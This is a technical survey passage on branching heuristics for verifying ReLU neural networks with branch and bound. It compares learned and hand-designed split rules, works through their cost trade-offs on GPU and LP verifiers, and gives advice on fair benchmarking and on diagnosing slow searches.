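A learned heuristic also has to save more time than its training takes. Jaeckle and colleagues generated the branching data in less than 24 hours on 10 CPUs and trained the GNN in about 6 hours. If each CPU ran one task at a time, this took at most about 250 hours of computation. With Gurobi, the GNN saved an average of 835 seconds per Base property, so it would make up for the time spent on data generation and training after about 1,060 properties.

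That estimate may be too low. At the earlier figure of roughly 200 seconds per sample, generating all 23,881 samples would take more than 1,300 hours on one core, and the break-even point would be about 5,700 properties. The two figures could be consistent if each CPU had several cores running in parallel. The bounding GNN needs another 72 hours, including data generation. Jaeckle and colleagues argue that users often verify a network repeatedly, which spreads the one-time computation over many properties.

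### Reinforcement learning in Marabou

Swisa and Katz also designed their method for repeated verification of the same network. They argue that a fixed heuristic makes no use of what a solver could learn from verifying earlier properties, and that the best rule may change during a search. Their agent chooses splits inside Marabou.

For each decision, the agent receives a description of the current subproblem, called the state. The state lists each ReLU's two bounds, whether it is active, inactive or unstable, its polarity, its BaBSR score, and its contribution to the sum of infeasibilities. It also includes the number of unstable neurons, the depth in the tree and the number of splits so far. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so its state contains about 1,800 numbers. Because the state includes the scores of existing heuristics, the agent can follow different heuristics in different subproblems.

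Each action is a choice of an unstable neuron and one of its two states, so there are up to 600 actions. Marabou must still rule out the other state to prove a true property. For a false property, a good choice of state can lead to a counterexample sooner.

The reward penalizes large subtrees, so a good action is one that leaves little work below it. The agent estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After an action leads to a reward r and a new state s′, training updates the estimate by

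Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γQ′(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

η is the learning rate, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and a′ is the action with the highest Q in the new state. Q′ is a separate copy of the neural network that estimates Q. Using one network both to choose a′ and to estimate its value tends to overestimate the reward, and the second copy reduces this error. During training the agent sometimes takes a random action so it can discover splits it would otherwise never try.

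Starting from random choices would waste many long searches, so Swisa and Katz also train the agent on demonstrations, which are stored decisions from an expert policy. An additional loss pushes the value of the expert's action above those of the alternatives. The agent can therefore begin by imitating a good heuristic and depart from it when it learns from its own experience that another split is better.

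The agent ran on the same ACAS Xu properties as Marabou's existing heuristics, with the same one-hour limit. The times for solved properties can be calculated from the published averages by subtracting an hour for each timeout.

| | Agent | Polarity | BaBSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: solved out of 170 | 147 | 143 | 145 |
| Safety: mean time | 693 s | 771 s | 776 s |
| Safety: mean time if solved | 238 s | 237 s | 289 s |
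| Safety: mean iterations | 838,987 | 795,487 | 779,218 |
| Robustness: solved out of 2,970 | 2,848 | 2,826 | 2,794 |
| Robustness: mean time | 328 s | 349 s | 377 s |
| Robustness: mean time if solved | 188 s | 183 s | 173 s |
| Robustness: mean iterations | 235,691 | 222,904 | 265,503 |

The agent solved the most properties in both sets and had the lowest average times. It was 10% faster than polarity on the safety properties and 6% faster on the robustness properties. The largest time reduction Swisa and Katz report, 56%, is relative to pseudo-impact on the robustness set.

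The agent's advantage over polarity comes from fewer timeouts. The average times on the properties each method solved were almost the same, but the agent's average includes some difficult properties that polarity could not finish, so the agent may still have been faster on the properties both solved. The overall advantage depends on the agent solving 4 more safety properties and 22 more robustness properties. Only one of those 22 was false, so choosing which state to explore first did little to help find counterexamples.

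Swisa and Katz also describe a substantial reduction in the number of iterations. The agent did use substantially fewer iterations than pseudo-impact, but it used over 5% more than polarity on both sets. These results do not show whether the agent's trees were smaller, because the number of iterations is different from tree size and also depends on how far each search got before timing out.

Every method used the same rule for the first three splits instead of its own, so the comparison did not test the decisions where a better choice might have saved the most work.

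The agent's design also makes it less portable than the GNN. The number of ReLUs in the network fixes the size of the agent's state and action set, whereas the GNN applies the same functions to each neuron of any network. All the ACAS Xu networks have the same number of ReLUs, so the experiments did not test transfer to networks of other sizes. Swisa and Katz list that as future work, along with reducing the computation needed for training.

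Swisa and Katz did not compare their agent with a learned alternative. The GNN of Jaeckle and colleagues would have been a natural baseline because it also chooses the neuron to split. Swisa and Katz, however, describe that GNN as choosing which open subproblem to explore next, and present their own method as different because it chooses the split.

### One-step gain or the whole search

The two methods learn from different measures of a good split. Lu and Kumar's target is the improvement in the two children, while Swisa and Katz's reward depends on the size of the subtree below them. These measures can rank splits differently, and tree size is closer to what a user cares about.

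For example, a split that closes one child and doesn't improve the other has the same m as a split that brings both children halfway to 0, even if the second split leads to a smaller tree. Both splits fall into the same class, so the ranking loss doesn't train the GNN to rank one above the other. A reward based on subtree size would favor the second split in that case.

The one-step target is much easier to learn from. Strong branching labels about 140 candidates in each subproblem, so Lu and Kumar's training set contains roughly 2.5 million labeled candidates. Each label depends only on that candidate's two bounds. With reinforcement learning, the solver follows one action at a time and may have to finish a long search to measure the size of that action's subtree. The size also depends on every later choice, so a good split can look bad if poor ones follow it. Demonstrations reduce trial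 and error but do not remove this problem.

Imitating strong branching also limits how much the GNN can be expected to gain. In the small integer programs that Dey and colleagues could solve optimally, strong branching produced trees that were, on average, at most twice the size of the smallest possible tree. If ReLU verification is similar, a method that minimized the size of the whole tree could at best halve the average size of strong branching's trees. Lu and Kumar do not report complete tree sizes for strong branching, so it is unclear how much of the gap between BaBSR and strong branching the GNN closed.

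Learning from the result of the search has worked well in other solvers. *Combinatorial optimization and reasoning with graph neural networks* describes a simple reinforcement-learning method that solved substantially more logical formulas within a time limit than VSIDS, the standard branching rule for these formulas.

For ReLU networks, imitation has the stronger results so far. The GNN's trees were about half the size of BaBSR's, while the agent took 6% to 10% less time than polarity. But these results don't show which training target is better, because the verifiers, networks and baselines all differ. The agent was compared with a heuristic that already did well on small networks, and the GNN was tested on properties chosen using BaBSR. A direct test would train the same model on the same network with each target in turn.

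Davis and colleagues note that learned heuristics need training in advance and usually depend on the training data, but they suggest that a learned model could also preselect candidates for lookahead, which would make the final choice. The simulated splits would show when the model's top-ranked neuron gains little, much as Lu and Kumar's fallback does, and the verifier could then choose another candidate.

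## Choosing a heuristic and checking that it pays

A branching heuristic saves time overall if solving the subproblems it avoids would have taken longer than making its decisions. This also depends on the verifier, because a decision that takes little time compared with solving a linear program can take longer than computing a quick bound on a GPU.

### The break-even rule

Every split takes one decision and two child bounds. If a decision takes d seconds, a bound takes b seconds and the search makes s splits, the total time is about

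T = s(2b + d).

For a tree of N subproblems this is about N(b + d/2), because the verifier splits roughly half of them. Suppose another heuristic takes d′ seconds per decision and makes s′ splits. It is faster if

s/s′ > (2b + d′)/(2b + d).

In other words, the tree has to shrink by a larger factor than the time per split grows.

Lu and Kumar's graph neural network (GNN) easily passes this test. On their Base network, a linear program took an average of 1.1 seconds and a GNN decision took 0.02 seconds. With two linear programs per split, each split took 2.22 seconds, compared with 2.2 for a rule that decides instantly, so the GNN had to remove only about 1% of the splits to break even. It removed at least half of the splits BaBSR needed. At roughly 200 seconds per decision, strong branching would have needed a tree about one-ninetieth the size to break even.

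The result can change when bounds take only milliseconds to compute. In De Palma and colleagues' tests on Base, their GPU verifier with BaBSR averaged 823 seconds and 146,700 subproblems, or 5.6 milliseconds per subproblem. Suppose, as an illustration, that each GNN decision still took 20 milliseconds. Each split creates two subproblems, so it would take about 31 milliseconds instead of 11, and the GNN would have to make the tree 64% smaller to match BaBSR's running time. It made the tree 37% smaller, so the verifier would have taken about 1.8 times as long as with BaBSR.

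In the tests, the GNN reduced the average time by 23%. The time per subproblem rose only from 5.6 to 6.8 milliseconds, probably because a GPU can score many subproblems at once.

The balance also depends on how much computation the verifier uses for each bound. According to MathWorks, α-β-CROWN by default takes 50 optimization steps to bound a subproblem during branch and bound, and k-FSB considers three candidates. If each step and each candidate's child bound counts as one backward pass, bounding the two children takes 100 passes. BaBSR adds one pass for its scores, and k-FSB adds seven, one for the scores and two for each candidate.

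| Steps per bound | Candidates | Passes per split: BaBSR | Passes per split: k-FSB | Reduction in tree size needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 101 | 107 | 6% |
| 10 | 3 | 21 | 27 | 22% |
| 50 | 200 | 101 | 501 | 80% |

The row with 10 steps uses the number in the developers' ACAS Xu configuration, which MathWorks reproduces. The row with 200 candidates uses the shortlist length that zhouxingshi set for GenBaB on the power-plant benchmark. These counts are rough because an optimization step also computes gradients, so it takes longer than a plain pass. k-FSB's real share of the time is therefore probably smaller.

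### How batching changes the calculation

A GPU verifier bounds many subproblems in each round. α-β-CROWN makes up to 64 splits in parallel by default, and its ACAS Xu configuration raises this to 1,000. If a full batch takes little longer than a single subproblem, running time depends on the number of rounds rather than the size of the search tree.

Shrinking a small tree may save very little time. With batches of 64 splits, a perfectly balanced tree with 63 splits takes 6 rounds and one with 31 splits takes 5, so halving the tree saves only a sixth of the time. Halving a balanced tree with 65,535 splits cuts the rounds from 1,029 to 517, which saves close to half.

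The tree's shape also affects running time, so two heuristics can produce trees of the same size and differ tenfold in time. If every split closes one child and leaves the other open, the verifier has only one subproblem to work on at a time, and 63 splits take 63 rounds.

Near the top of the tree, the verifier can compute candidate bounds in the unused part of a batch, so choosing a split adds almost no time. Once the batch is full, the pass counts above apply again.

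### Cost-adjusted branching

The break-even rule treats b as a constant, but b depends on which neuron the verifier splits. A split doesn't change the pre-activation bounds in its own layer or earlier ones, so the verifier recomputes only the bounds in later layers, and splitting an early neuron takes more computation. This extra computation made each subproblem take about a quarter longer with mSR than with BaBSR on De Palma and colleagues' Deep network.

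Ferrari and colleagues include this difference in the choice of neuron. Their cost-adjusted branching divides each neuron's score by the estimated cost of splitting it, then splits the neuron with the highest quotient. It works with any score. The estimated cost is the number of arithmetic operations needed to recompute the bounds. For a split in layer k of a network with L layers, it is

Σ 2dᵢCᵢ, summed over the layers from i = k + 1 to L.

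Here dᵢ is the number of neurons in layer i, and Cᵢ is the cost of a backward pass from one of them to the inputs. The factor of 2 covers the lower and upper bounds. To get Cᵢ, the verifier adds up the cost of every layer the pass goes through:

- A fully connected layer costs one operation per weight.
- A convolution layer costs its number of neurons times the square of its kernel width.
- A ReLU layer costs one operation per neuron and one per multi-neuron constraint.

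In a fully connected network with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 ReLUs and one output, a split without multi-neuron constraints takes about 6.1 million operations in the first hidden layer, 4.1 million in the second and 61,000 in the third. A neuron in the first layer is therefore chosen over one in the third only if its score is at least about 100 times as high.

Such a strong preference for late layers can make verification slower. Total time is proportional to the time per split, but it grows exponentially as the gains get smaller. Suppose the gap is 10 and the verifier can make either splits that gain 5 in both children and take 6 units of time, or splits that gain 2 in both children and take 2 units. Gain divided by time is 0.83 for the first kind and 1 for the second, so the adjustment selects the second. Closing the gap then takes 31 splits and 62 units of time, whereas the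 first kind would close it in 3 splits and 18 units.

Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge that a split also affects how much computation every later step needs, but they found that counting only the immediate computation was a good approximation. They tested the adjustment on the two residual networks from their comparison of branching rules. Each cell gives the percentage of images verified and the mean time.

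| Score | Multi-neuron constraints | ResNet6-A: plain | ResNet6-A: adjusted | ResNet6-B: plain | ResNet6-B: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | No | 42%, 247.1 s | 46%, 219.3 s | 61%, 78.3 s | 63%, 64.9 s |
| BaBSR | Yes | 47%, 212.8 s | 48%, 202.7 s | 63%, 65.5 s | 65%, 51.1 s |
| Active constraint score | Yes | 51%, 186.4 s | 55%, 170.7 s | 65%, 52.0 s | 67%, 37.8 s |

In all six comparisons, the adjustment increased the number of images verified by between one and four out of 100 and reduced mean time by 5% to 27%. With the active constraint score, it sped up verification on every property that needed splitting, by about 50% on average.

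The mean times show a smaller benefit because of timeouts. On ResNet6-A, the best version left 20 images undecided after 600 seconds each. If the mean covers all 100 images, these timeouts account for about 120 seconds of the 170.7-second mean.

Ferrari and colleagues say the adjustment works particularly well with multi-neuron constraints, which make the computation needed for bounding vary more. The times on ResNet6-B support this. But on ResNet6-A, the adjustment helped BaBSR verify four more images without the constraints and only one more with them.

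The operation count also leaves out memory, which limits how many subproblems fit in a batch. On ResNet6-B, Ferrari and colleagues used batches of 4 for splits in the first ReLU layer and 256 for splits in the last. On a GPU, the difference in running time between early and late splits may therefore be even larger than the formula suggests.

### The methods side by side

In this table, K is the number of unstable neurons and n is the number of linear layers.

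| Method | Information used | Computation per decision | Training | Best controlled evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong branching | Both child bounds of every candidate | 2K bounds | None | Average trees at most twice the optimal size, on small integer programs |
| BaBSR | Backward coefficients, biases, triangle heights | 1 backward pass | None | In Marabou, solved 1,192 of 2,355 properties; pseudo-impact solved 1,174 |
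| Polarity | Pre-activation bounds | A few operations per neuron | None | On ACAS Xu robustness, 144 timeouts; BaBSR had 176 |
| Pseudo-impact | Past changes in total ReLU violation | A few operations per neuron | None | On a wide MNIST network, solved 405 properties; BaBSR solved 370 |
| DeepSplit | Errors passed to later layers | 1 forward pass | None | Tree about 20 times smaller than with its direct score alone, on one network |
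| Active constraint score | Multipliers of multi-neuron constraints | Weighted sums | None | Verified 51% of images on ResNet6-A; BaBSR verified 47% |
| Directional relaxation gap | Error at the spurious counterexample | A few operations per neuron | None | Fewer mean branches than BaBSR on two of four networks |
| Upper Planet Bias | Multipliers from the last bound | 1 backward pass | None | 3% to 11% less mean time than FSB |
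| FSB | BaBSR's scores and a few child bounds | Up to 4(n − 1) child bounds | None | 42% to 89% fewer subproblems than BaBSR |
| Lookahead | Two simulated levels of splits | 60 or 90 rounds of bound propagation | None | 7.5% to 21.9% less mean time than FSB |
| GNN | Bounds, weights, linear-program solution | 2 forward and 2 backward passes | About 30 hours | 50% to 60% fewer branches than BaBSR |
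| Reinforcement-learning agent | Bounds, neuron states, existing scores | 1 run of a trained network | Yes, time not reported | 6% to 10% less mean time than polarity |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because the baselines, networks and bounding methods differ. It is more useful together with the break-even rule. If a verifier solves a linear program for each subproblem, it can use any method in the table except strong branching without too much overhead. If it computes each bound in a few passes and its batches are already full, anything slower than a one-pass score or a very short shortlist will probably take more time than it saves. The GNN makes sense only for someone with hundreds or thousands of similar properties to verify.

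### What current verifiers use

α-β-CROWN uses k-FSB by default. Its other options for ReLUs are BaBSR, FSB, a faster version of k-FSB, and "sb", which ranks neurons using CROWN results from intermediate layers. For functions other than ReLUs, the default is GenBaB's shortcut estimate.

In α-β-CROWN, the setting for the number of candidates applies to the "fsb" option as well as to k-FSB, but in De Palma and colleagues' published FSB, the length of the shortlist depends on the number of layers. A result for "FSB in α-β-CROWN" may therefore not describe the published method, and a paper that reports such a result should state the number of candidates used.

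α-β-CROWN can also split input ranges instead of neurons. The MATLAB reference page gives a sample configuration that turns this on, with the same batch size and number of steps as the ACAS Xu configuration. For a network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, it is worth trying before any change of neuron score.

Davis and colleagues regard pseudo-impact as the strongest existing heuristic in Marabou. Marabou also offers polarity and BaBSR, which both did much better than pseudo-impact on ACAS Xu, so it makes sense to test all three on small networks.

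The 2025 ranking of VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, lists seven tools and does not include Marabou. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces each team's description of its tool. NeuralSAT came second without tuning its parameters for individual benchmarks. PyRAT, which came third, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. CORA, which came fourth, splits inputs and ReLUs at the same time.

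These descriptions cover bounds in much more detail than the choice of neurons. The entry for α-β-CROWN, which won, lists several ways to tighten bounds but does not name the score it uses to choose a ReLU. The tool's main new feature in 2025 removes parts of the input region that cannot contain a violation and tightens the bounds of hidden neurons. The team reports that this feature cut both problem size and running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

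### Setting up a fair test

A fair test runs the same verifier twice, changing only the branching rule and keeping the bounding method, number of optimization steps, batch size, hardware and time limit the same. For each property, the tester records the result, the number of subproblems, the time spent on decisions and the total time. A rule can reduce the number of subproblems but still be slower overall if it takes too long to choose each split, so the tester needs both the count and the times. The count also helps show whether a speedup came from better splits.

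Proved and refuted properties need separate results. The order in which a verifier visits subproblems makes little difference when it proves a property, because it has to close all of them, but a lucky order can end the search early when the property is false, because one counterexample is enough. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) introduces Oliva, a verifier that changes only this order. It chooses neurons with DeepSplit's score and computes bounds exactly as its baseline does. Oliva was particularly effective on false properties, which shows how much a verifier can gain on them without choosing better splits.

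Many properties never reach the branching heuristic, because α-β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample and then tries to prove the property without splitting. Including these properties in a comparison makes any difference between heuristics look smaller. In Davis and colleagues' tests on CIFAR10-ResNet, the verifier with FSB solved 59 properties but proved only 19 of them by branch and bound. Lookahead reduced the mean time by 7.5% on properties proved by branch and bound and by 4% on all solved properties.

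Repeated runs show how much of a difference is due to chance. α-β-CROWN starts its counterexample search from 64 random points. It has settings for the random seed and for deterministic computation, which is slower and off by default. Zhang and colleagues ran a randomized version of Oliva five times on every property. In each run, it usually took between half and twice as long as the deterministic version, but their main tables report only one random run. Several comparisons of branching heuristics show a lead of one or two solved properties, which could disappear with another seed.

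It also helps to count the properties that only one method solved. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, α-β-CROWN solved 307 of 690 properties and the baseline solved 276. α-β-CROWN solved 111 that the baseline did not, but missed 80 that the baseline solved. Running both, one after the other, would therefore solve 387.

### Averages that leave out timeouts

When running times are averaged only over solved properties, each method's average covers a different set, because a better method usually solves more of the hard properties. Davis and colleagues report such averages for Marabou. The last column below gives averages over all properties, assuming that every unsolved property ran for the full 1,800 seconds.

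| Benchmark and heuristic | Solved | Mean time, solved only | Mean time with timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAP, BaBSR | 30 of 235 | 29.0 s | 1,574 s |
| NAP, BaBSR with lookahead | 47 of 235 | 3.7 s | 1,441 s |
| NN4Sys, pseudo-impact | 82 of 120 | 149.9 s | 672 s |
| NN4Sys, pseudo-impact with lookahead | 94 of 120 | 238.1 s | 577 s |

Lookahead appears 87% faster on NAP and 59% slower on NN4Sys when only solved properties are counted. When timeouts are included, it is 8% faster on NAP and 14% on NN4Sys.

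Counting timeouts at the limit makes two methods look alike when both fail on many of the same properties, because those failures dominate both averages. Ferrari and colleagues avoid this by counting the subproblems each method needs to reach the same lower bound. They set that bound to 0 if both methods proved the property, and otherwise to the lower of the two final bounds, so the comparison still includes unfinished searches.

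A cactus plot is another solution, since it shows how many properties each method solves within any given time and so lets the reader choose the limit. In Davis and colleagues' plot for NAP, lookahead is behind at short limits, where its overhead matters most, and ahead at longer ones.

### Properties chosen with one contestant

Lu and Kumar tuned their properties to be moderately hard for BaBSR, and later comparisons on the same networks have the same bias. Zhang and colleagues also used their baseline to set the size of each perturbation, but they searched only for a size at which the baseline needed more than one subproblem.

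This condition depends only on whether the baseline settles the property at the root. Oliva computes the same bound there, so the filter affects both verifiers equally. The filter may be unfair to α-β-CROWN or NeuralSAT, which compute bounds differently and might have settled some of the excluded properties less easily.

Testers can avoid the problem by using fixed perturbation sizes, or a public benchmark whose properties were selected without using any of the methods being compared. If they have to remove trivial properties, the fairest filter drops only those that every method settles without splitting.

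### Comparisons of whole tools

Zhang and colleagues ran every tool on a machine with eight processor cores and list no GPU. On the 173 properties for the Base network, the randomized version of Oliva solved 159, α-β-CROWN solved 58, and Oliva's baseline solved 42. α-β-CROWN's design relies on a GPU, so its result is weak evidence about its branching rule. Comparing Oliva with its baseline is much more informative because they share both the bounds and the neuron score.

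VNN-COMP is fairer to the tools but does not isolate their heuristics either, because its ranking compares tuned combinations of bounds, counterexample searches, hardware and branching rules. In 2025, each team could choose between machines of equal cost, including one with a modern GPU and one with 64 processor cores. Teams had to fix their parameters before the final test sets became public, as reported by Kaulen and colleagues and by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, likewise describe standard hardware and parameters supplied by the tools' developers.

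The 2025 scoring also gave no credit for speed. A correct answer earned 10 points however long it took, a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. A heuristic that halved the time on every solved property would have raised the score only if it also let the verifier solve more properties within the time limit.

### Diagnosing a slow search

Before changing the heuristic, it helps to estimate whether a better one could finish the proof at all. If every split raises the lower bound by g in both children, closing a gap of G takes about 2^(G/g) splits. With a root bound of −3 and typical gains of 0.1, the tree has 30 levels of splits and about 2.1 billion subproblems, which would take about 139 days at 5.6 milliseconds each. Doubling the gains would cut the tree to 15 levels and the time to about 6 minutes. This estimate is crude because gains vary within a tree, but it shows roughly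 how much larger the gains would have to be.

A log of each split's layer, score, child bounds and time helps to identify the cause.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Both children stay close to the parent's bound | The score ranks the wrong neurons | Let a second heuristic propose a neuron and keep the better split, or lengthen the shortlist |
| One child closes and the other barely improves, again and again | Lopsided splits | Score candidates by the worse child |
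| High scores, small measured gains | Large biases, or effects the score leaves out | Rank by λ times triangle height, or compute child bounds |
| Nearly all scores are close to zero | The score has run out of information | Switch to a backup score |
| Small tree, long running time | Slow decisions, or many splits in early layers | Shorten the shortlist, or adjust scores for cost |
| GPU mostly idle | Too few open subproblems to fill a batch | Use longer shortlists or lookahead until the batch fills |
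| A few subproblems stay below 0 after many splits | The property may be false | Repeat the counterexample search in those subproblems |
| Every heuristic stalls at a similar bound | The relaxation is too loose | Tighten the bounds, or split inputs if there are only a few |

Comparing scores with measured gains is especially useful because it needs no extra bounds. If the scores predict the gains well near the root but poorly deeper in the tree, the user can keep the fast heuristic near the root and switch to computing child bounds further down. This reverses the usual advice to do the most computation near the root, so it is worth testing on a few properties before using it on a whole set.

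If several heuristics stall at the same point, tighter bounds will probably help more than another branching score. On Ferrari and colleagues' residual networks, adding multi-neuron constraints reduced the number of subproblems by two to three orders of magnitude, more than changing the branching score did.
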